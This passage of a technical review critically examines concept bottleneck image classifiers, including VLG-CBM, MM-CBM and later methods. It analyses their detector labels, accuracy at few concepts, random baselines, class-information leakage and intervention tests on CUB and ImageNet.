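Precision hardly changes between the thresholds in the table, which is surprising because a higher threshold should remove more wrong boxes than right ones. For a hypothetical concept with 1,000 real instances and the table's average values, the detector would give about 993 correct labels and 396 wrong ones at a threshold of 0.10, and 871 correct and 352 wrong at 0.20. Raising the threshold therefore removes 122 correct labels and 44 wrong ones, almost the same mix as in the labels it keeps. In this range, the detector's confidence is almost no help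 in telling correct labels from wrong ones.

The figures might even come from a detector that marks almost every concept as present. A labeller that always did so would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of searched images that show the concept. If that share is around 0.7, the detector at 0.10 is hardly better. Srivastava and colleagues don't report the share, so we can't tell whether this is the case. The test also covers only CUB's standard attributes, and the language model's phrases, such as "black v on the back", may be harder to detect.

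A detector that produces too many false positives would also be poor at filtering out concepts that can't be seen. Srivastava and colleagues describe this filtering as automatic, but a concept stays in the vocabulary if even one box for it in the training set passes the threshold. Zhao and colleagues show VLG-CBM's explanations for three birds. "Distinctive song" contributes 0.15 to one decision, and "similar to other vireo species" contributes 3.92 to another, nearly a third of the total.

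The last column of the table shows that final accuracy hardly changes when an eighth of the correct labels are lost. This could mean that training copes well with imperfect labels. It could also mean that the accuracy comes mainly from the link between labels and species, which the threshold leaves in place.

### Accuracy with few concepts

The abstract of the VLG-CBM paper reports that the method outperforms earlier ones by "at least 4.27% and up to 51.09%" at NEC 5. The upper figure is the gap to LM4CV on CIFAR-100, and the paper's results show larger gaps to LM4CV on ImageNet (55.97 points) and CUB (56.75 points). These gaps are weak evidence of VLG-CBM's quality because LM4CV does so poorly at NEC 5. With only five concepts for all 200 species in CUB, it classified 3.63% of the birds correctly, far fewer than a random CBL did.

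The best earlier method on each dataset is a more useful comparison. Each cell below gives the accuracy at NEC 5 (ANEC-5), then the average accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30 (ANEC-avg), both in per cent.

| Dataset | Backbone | VLG-CBM | Best earlier method | Random CBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 88.55 / 88.63 | 84.05 / 85.43 (LF-CBM) | 67.55 / 77.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 65.73 / 66.48 | 56.52 / 62.24 (LF-CBM) | 29.52 / 47.21 |
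| ImageNet | CLIP | 59.74 / 62.70 | 52.88 / 62.24 (LF-CBM) | 18.04 / 39.63 |
| CUB | CLIP | 60.38 / 66.03 | 41.97 / 59.27 (LaBo) | 25.37 / 40.13 |
| CUB | ResNet-18, trained on CUB | 75.79 / 75.82 | 53.51 / 69.11 (LF-CBM) | 68.91 / 73.44 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 41.92 / 42.55 | 37.65 / 42.10 (LF-CBM) | 17.57 / 28.62 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 73.15 / 73.98 | 60.30 / 67.92 (LF-CBM) | 41.49 / 61.97 |

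VLG-CBM is ahead in every row. At NEC 5, its lead over the best earlier method ranges from 4.27 points on Places365 to 22.28 on CUB with the bird-trained backbone. Averaged over six NEC levels, the lead is at most 6.76 points, and it is under half a point on Places365 and on ImageNet with CLIP, so most of the advantage appears when each class may use only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues report no error bars, because they thought repeated runs would take too much compute, and they fixed the random seed. The leads of around 20 points are too large for this to matter, but a lead of 0.45 points could be due to chance.

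Comparisons that don't hold NEC equal can turn out differently. Zhao and colleagues trained eight earlier CBMs, including VLG-CBM, on 11 datasets with CLIP features. VLG-CBM had the highest accuracy of the eight on CIFAR-10 (89.6%) and CUB (68.0%), but its 65.7% on ImageNet was below LF-CBM's 67.5% and LaBo's 72.1%.

Zhao and colleagues object to NEC because controlling it requires changing the training and tuning the penalty. They propose a score calculated after training, $\mathrm{ACC}/(\log_k m)^{0.25}$, where $m$ is the number of concepts in the vocabulary and $k$ is the minimum number of yes-or-no answers needed to tell the classes apart. For 200 species $k$ is 8, so a model with 512 concepts has its accuracy divided by $3^{0.25}$, or about 1.32. VLG-CBM had the best average score among the earlier methods. The score is easier to compute than NEC, but it favors small vocabularies and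 does not detect when a concept is really a species label.

### Random concepts on a backbone trained for birds

On CUB, the random layer's accuracy at NEC 5 is high with the bird-trained backbone but falls to 25.37% with CLIP features. Both tests used the same birds, number of random concepts and limit per species, so the difference must come from the features.

A network trained to recognise these species already places photographs of the same species close together in its feature space and those of different species further apart. Even a random direction through that space will therefore separate some species from most others. Among 512 such directions, the final layer can find about five useful ones for each species.

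Srivastava and colleagues regard accuracy at NEC 5 as a good measure of the meaningful information in a concept layer, since random layers do much worse there. This works reasonably well for the other six rows, where VLG-CBM leads the random layer by 21 to 42 points. With the bird-trained backbone, the lead is only 6.88 points, and LF-CBM is 15.40 points below the random layer. If accuracy at NEC 5 measured meaningful information, this result would imply that untrained weights capture more about birds than concepts learned from CLIP do.

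So an ANEC-5 of 75.79% is hard to interpret without the random baseline, especially when the backbone has been trained on the same classes. Even the 6.88 points above that baseline may not come from meaningful concepts, because labels that depend on the species would also raise VLG-CBM above a random layer. The experiment with random words suggests that such labels could account for the whole gap.

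### Do the explanations improve?

Accuracy tests an explanation only indirectly. Srivastava and colleagues also tested explanations more directly, by asking workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare VLG-CBM's five main concepts for an image with those of another method. The scale ran from 1 (the other method's explanation was much more reasonable) to 5 (VLG-CBM's was much more reasonable), with 3 meaning no difference. Three workers rated each of 200 images per comparison, and the average was 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV. With 600 ratings per comparison, the preference for VLG-CBM is probably real, but it is small. The ratings also measure how reasonable the explanations look, and raters can't see whether the score for "black face" depends on the face or on the species.

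The same weakness affects the paper's picture galleries, which show the five highest-scoring images for concepts such as "black face" and "small black head". The images fit the names, but the "black face" images would also fit if the score detected only one black-faced species.

VLG-CBM's explanations rarely cite missing features, which makes them easier to read, since people seldom identify a bird by the colours it lacks. LF-CBM's explanations often do, as in "NOT a brown and white color scheme". On CUB, such negative concepts made up 23.10% of the 28,950 entries in LF-CBM's top-five lists and 0.56% of those in VLG-CBM's. This difference does not show whether the positive concepts are correct.

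For classification, at least, the location of the boxes contributed almost nothing. Srivastava and colleagues varied how often they cropped the CUB photographs to the boxes. Cropping removes everything outside the box, so it should help if the boxes teach the model to look in the right place. Accuracy at NEC 5 was 75.73% with no cropping and 75.83% at the best setting, a difference of about six test photographs. Cropping every time reduced accuracy to 72.29%.

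A test with altered backgrounds supports the same conclusion. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds from CUB onto scenes from Places365, which misleads models that rely on a species' usual surroundings. An ordinary network fell from 76.70% on CUB to 69.83% on Waterbirds, and VLG-CBM at NEC 5 fell from 75.79% to the same 69.83%. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably offer this as evidence that the bottleneck doesn't harm generalisation. But a model that relied on heads, wings and beaks should have lost less accuracy than the ordinary network when only the background changed, and VLG-CBM's drop was smaller by less than one percentage point.

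Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge one limitation, the method's dependence on large pretrained models, especially the detector. They note that earlier methods depend on CLIP in the same way, expect better detectors to improve the results, and suggest training on the exact outlines of concepts instead of boxes. A better detector would reduce the 28% of positive labels that are wrong, but it still wouldn't label concepts it isn't prompted to find.

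## What have later training methods changed?

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents MM-CBM, VLG-CBM's direct successor, which adds concept layers to CLIP. Ge Yan and Weng worked on both methods. Like VLG-CBM, MM-CBM searches each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, but it uses the resulting labels differently. With MM-CBM, a user can describe a class in words, even one absent from the training data, and see which concepts connect it to an image.

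### Matching an image to a class name

MM-CBM has two CBLs, one for images and one for text, on top of CLIP's frozen encoders. The image layer learns from yes-or-no labels, as in VLG-CBM, but the labels come from a different grounded object detector, OWLv2. The text layer learns how closely each concept is related to a class name, using a language model's phrase-similarity scores as labels. For example, the concept "a customer" has a label of 0.36 for the class "barbershop" and 0.31 for "barber chair".

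To compare an image with class $j$, the model sets all negative concept scores to zero, which gives a list $I^+$ for the image and a list $T_j^+$ for the class name. It multiplies the two lists concept by concept and adds up only the $n$ largest products:

$$z_j = e^{\tau}\,\frac{\sum \text{top-}n\,(I^+ \odot T_j^+)}{\lVert I^+ \rVert_2\,\lVert T_j^+ \rVert_2}.$$

Suppose an image scores 3 for "a red head", 2 for "a white belly", 1 for "a long bill" and −2 for "webbed feet", and the text layer gives a woodpecker 2, 1, 1 and −1. The model sets negative scores to zero, so the products are 6, 2, 1 and 0. With $n = 2$, it adds only the two largest, which gives 8. Dividing by the Euclidean lengths of the two zeroed lists gives 0.87, which is then multiplied by a learned scale, $e^{\tau}$. If the model kept negative scores, "webbed feet" would contribute $(-2)\times(-1) = 2$, and a missing feature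 would count as evidence of a match.

Shi and colleagues removed the fitted final layer because it restricts a model to a fixed set of classes and can predict those classes even from random concept scores. But when the set of classes is fixed, the text layer's output for each class name is a list of concept weights, which training adjusts. MM-CBM therefore in effect keeps a final layer but restricts it. The weights can't be negative, and the similarity labels pull them towards plausible values.

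### A new route for leakage

MM-CBM trains both concept layers with a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{INT}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACC}}.$$

MM-CBM trains its concepts and classifier jointly, using a loss with two terms. The first term measures how far the concept scores are from their image and text labels, and the second is the cross-entropy between the predicted and true classes. Class errors therefore change the concept scores directly, which couldn't happen in VLG-CBM because it trained its concepts first and froze them. Margeloiu and colleagues had linked joint training to leakage in the x-ray models.

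We can't infer the strength of this effect from the weight of 0.2, because the two losses have different scales. Shi and colleagues varied the weight and found that adding the concept loss gave better accuracy than the class loss alone. This comparison doesn't measure leakage, and they report neither a leakage score nor a test with random words, so it is unclear whether the new route matters in practice.

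### Most of the gain is on ImageNet

The main comparison uses the same CLIP backbone for both methods and reports accuracy at NEC 5.

| Dataset | MM-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.69% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.34% | 65.73% |
| CUB | 58.79% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet | 70.49% | 59.74% |
| Average | 71.08% | 68.60% |

Without ImageNet, MM-CBM's average would be slightly below VLG-CBM's. The abstract reports a much larger average improvement of 23.28%, but this is over the mean of four earlier methods. One of them, LM4CV, averages 18.94%, which lowers the mean to 47.8%.

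The limit of five concepts is also looser for MM-CBM, which keeps explanations equally short but makes more concepts available for each class. In VLG-CBM, each class has the same five or so nonzero weights for every image. MM-CBM selects the five largest products separately for every image and class, so the explanations for two photographs of the same species can use entirely different concepts.

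When trained on each dataset with a larger CLIP backbone, MM-CBM was on average 3.94 points less accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features. Shi and colleagues also trained a version on captioned web images with 15,000 general concepts, then tested it on datasets it had not trained on. On CUB, it classified 36.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 62.3% for CLIP, even though it could use all its positive concepts instead of five. They suggest that the general vocabulary lacks some of the details needed to tell bird species apart.

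### Do the corrections reveal the answer?

If concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, correcting them should improve predictions. Shi and colleagues tested this on the full ImageNet and CUB test sets by adding a fixed amount to the score of each concept that the detector had labelled as present in an image. As a control, they shuffled the labels across concepts, keeping the number of raised scores the same. They also tried two more drastic changes.

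| Change to the image's concept scores | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Raise the concepts labelled present | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Raise shuffled concepts | 81.08% | 53.54% |
| Keep only the concepts labelled present | 50.73% | 52.50% |
| Replace all scores with yes-or-no labels | 49.41% | 58.64% |

The correction fixed 41.08% of the errors on ImageNet and 60.67% on CUB, but it turned 2.67% and 9.92% of the correct predictions into errors. An increase four times as large left accuracy lower than it started on both datasets.

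These gains are hard to interpret without knowing which concepts the detector searched for in the test images. It probably searched for those listed for each image's true class, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. The method labels training images this way, and a separate ImageNet analysis also relies on a list of searched concepts for each image. If the test labels came from the same searches, every concept that the correction raises is on the true class's list, so the correction partly reveals the correct class.

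In the separate analysis, removing all concepts outside each image's list raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%. This used no information about which listed concepts were visible, yet the gain of 4.55 points is close to the correction's 5.32. The shuffled control can't show whether the correction's gain comes from information about visible concepts or only from knowledge of the class, because shuffling breaks the labels' connection to the true class as well as to the concept names. A better control would give each image the labels of another photograph from the same class. If accuracy rose as much, knowledge of the class would be enough to explain the gain.

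The fourth row of the table is a further reason for doubt. Keeping every concept on an image's list gave 86.46% on ImageNet, but keeping only the concepts labelled present gave 50.73%. If the labels came from those lists, the drop came from removing listed concepts that the detector did not find. The detector may have missed some visible concepts, and an image with no detected concepts has no scores left to classify it. But we would also expect a large drop if the scores reflected which class a concept belongs to more than whether it is visible.

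### Leaving unknown labels out of the loss

Like VLG-CBM, the main version of MM-CBM gives a concept the label 0 if the detector never searched for it. Shi and colleagues also tested a masked loss, which ignores these cases. With $\Omega$ as the set of image-concept pairs that the detector checked, $s_{ik}$ as the score and $o_{ik}$ as the label, the image loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mask}} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega}\mathrm{BCE}(s_{ik}, o_{ik}).$$

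On ImageNet, masking lowered accuracy only from 81.91% to 81.44%, but on average 106 more unsearched concepts per image scored above 0.5. Removing the unsearched concepts no longer helped and instead lowered accuracy slightly, to 80.86%.

A human check of 453 image-concept pairs supports the change. In 72.9% of the sampled cases where a concept outside the list had a high score, people could see the concept, so a label of 0 would have been wrong. Shi and colleagues now recommend masking when labels are incomplete, although their main results don't use it.

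Masking doesn't solve the whole problem, because the detector still searches for each concept only in certain classes. If a concept is on only one class's list and the detector finds it in every photograph of that class, the concept layer gets no negative examples of it and could learn to give it a high score in every image.

The same human check found that 90.7% of OWLv2's positive labels were correct, but the detector struggles with actions and relationships. In a test on 236 pairs of phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", it ranked the correct phrase higher only 53.81% of the time. It also accepted 97.03% of the wrong phrases, apparently because the objects they named were present.

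### Which concepts drive the decision?

MM-CBM has better evidence that its explanations list the concepts behind a prediction. In separate tests, Shi and colleagues kept only the three concepts that contributed most to each class score, or removed only those three. For comparison, they repeated both tests with three randomly chosen concepts that contributed positively.

| Test | ImageNet | CUB |
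|---|---|---|
| Keep the top three | 79.16% | 72.59% |
| Keep three at random | 54.91% | 57.24% |
| Remove the top three | 12.87% | 7.58% |
| Remove three at random | 47.80% | 27.24% |

The first comparison tests *sufficiency*, whether the listed concepts are enough to reproduce the prediction, and the second tests *comprehensiveness*, whether the prediction depends on them. MM-CBM does well on both, but neither test checks whether the concepts' names are right.

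The researchers used GPT-4o to examine 60 CUB concepts. It judged the named concept to be present in 66.67% of groups of high-scoring images and 30.83% of random groups. The names are therefore informative, but a third of the high-scoring groups didn't match.

### Adding classes over time

Weng's group returned to similarity-based labels in CI-CBM, which learns classes in stages without keeping earlier images. Javadi and colleagues add a loss that keeps old concept scores close to their previous values. To approximate each old class when retraining the final layer, they shift the features of the most similar new class to the old class's stored average. Across their main tests, accuracy averaged 2.6 points below that of a model that kept every image. On CIFAR-100 with ten stages, the shifted features raised accuracy from 26.3% to 68.8%, while the loss that preserves the concepts added 0.6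 points. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that old concepts have kept their meaning. The final layer also has 35 to 55 nonzero weights per class, far more than VLG-CBM at NEC 5.

In *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that CI-CBM learns new concepts without evidence from earlier classes. If "webbed feet" first appears with geese, the duck photographs from earlier training have already been discarded. Their method, RetroCBM, stores summary statistics that let it learn the new concept as if it still had those images. They tested this on CUB by using an image-text model to pick the tenth of old-class images that best matched each new concept. RetroCBM ranked 48.5% of these in its own top tenth, against 23.0% for CI-CBM. Its average accuracy over the stages was 18.1% higher in relative terms.

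Ji and colleagues also point out that a classifier can exploit consistent concept errors. If webbed feet always score lower on ducks than on geese, even when they are equally visible, the classifier can use that error to tell the two birds apart. A strong penalty on this behaviour roughly halved how often similar classes swapped places when reference concept scores replaced the predicted ones. The penalty also reduced accuracy on CUB by about 12 points.

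### Other ways to limit leakage

Several other groups have tried to prevent leakage by changing the loss, the architecture or the source of the concepts. Moreau and colleagues added a leakage penalty to the training loss of their model, f-CBM. It penalises concept scores that carry more or less information about the class than the concept labels do. On illustrated news articles, this cut task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The full model, which also has a more flexible final layer, was the only one of four methods whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts. But the labels are similarity scores from pretrained models, and the penalty doesn't remove any extra information about the class that they already contain.

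In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) note that two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. Their method, CBM-Suite, therefore adds a nonlinear step inside the concept layer. With this step, replacing relevant concepts with random ones lowered accuracy by about 25 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with almost no change in a linear version. Accuracy now depends more on the choice of concepts, but the final layer still doesn't have to use their meanings, because the part of the concept layer after the nonlinear step is linear and the final layer can combine its outputs freely. They also train the final layer to imitate an unrestricted classifier, which raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, and they acknowledge that the resulting models still need testing for leakage.

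*Concept Flow Models* replaces the single bottleneck with a tree of small ones, each with its own set of concepts. A picture of a cat might first go to "animal" instead of "vehicle", then to "domesticated". On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 91.59% accuracy with about seven effective concepts per class, while LaBo reached 90.93% with about 58. LaBo had no sparsity penalty in this comparison, which makes its count unusually high. When random phrases replaced the concepts, the tree's accuracy fell to 76.46%, against 89.20% for a single bottleneck. The tree therefore limits leakage considerably, but its accuracy with meaningless concepts is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. It also relies on CLIP similarities, and one explanation for a belted kingfisher included "orange streaks" that the bird didn't have.

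M-CBM, from De Santis and colleagues, draws its candidate concepts from what the backbone has already learned. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks features into many units of which only a few are active at once. GPT-4.1 names each unit after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that don't. It then labels up to 1,000 images per concept, drawn from across the classes, and the concept layer is trained on these labels with a masked loss. Because the negative examples come from many classes, M-CBM avoids the main weakness of VLG-CBM's searches. But if the backbone was trained to recognise species, some units may respond to only one species. GPT-4.1 is instructed not to use class names, so it might name such a unit something like "yellow head".

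Weng's group has also worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on concept bottleneck sparse autoencoders, which remove units that are hard to interpret or control and add units for concepts the user chooses. M-CBM limits each prediction to about five concepts and, at that limit, is more accurate than earlier CBMs. De Santis says in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that models without a bottleneck still perform better. The article lists leakage among the problems the researchers want to study next.
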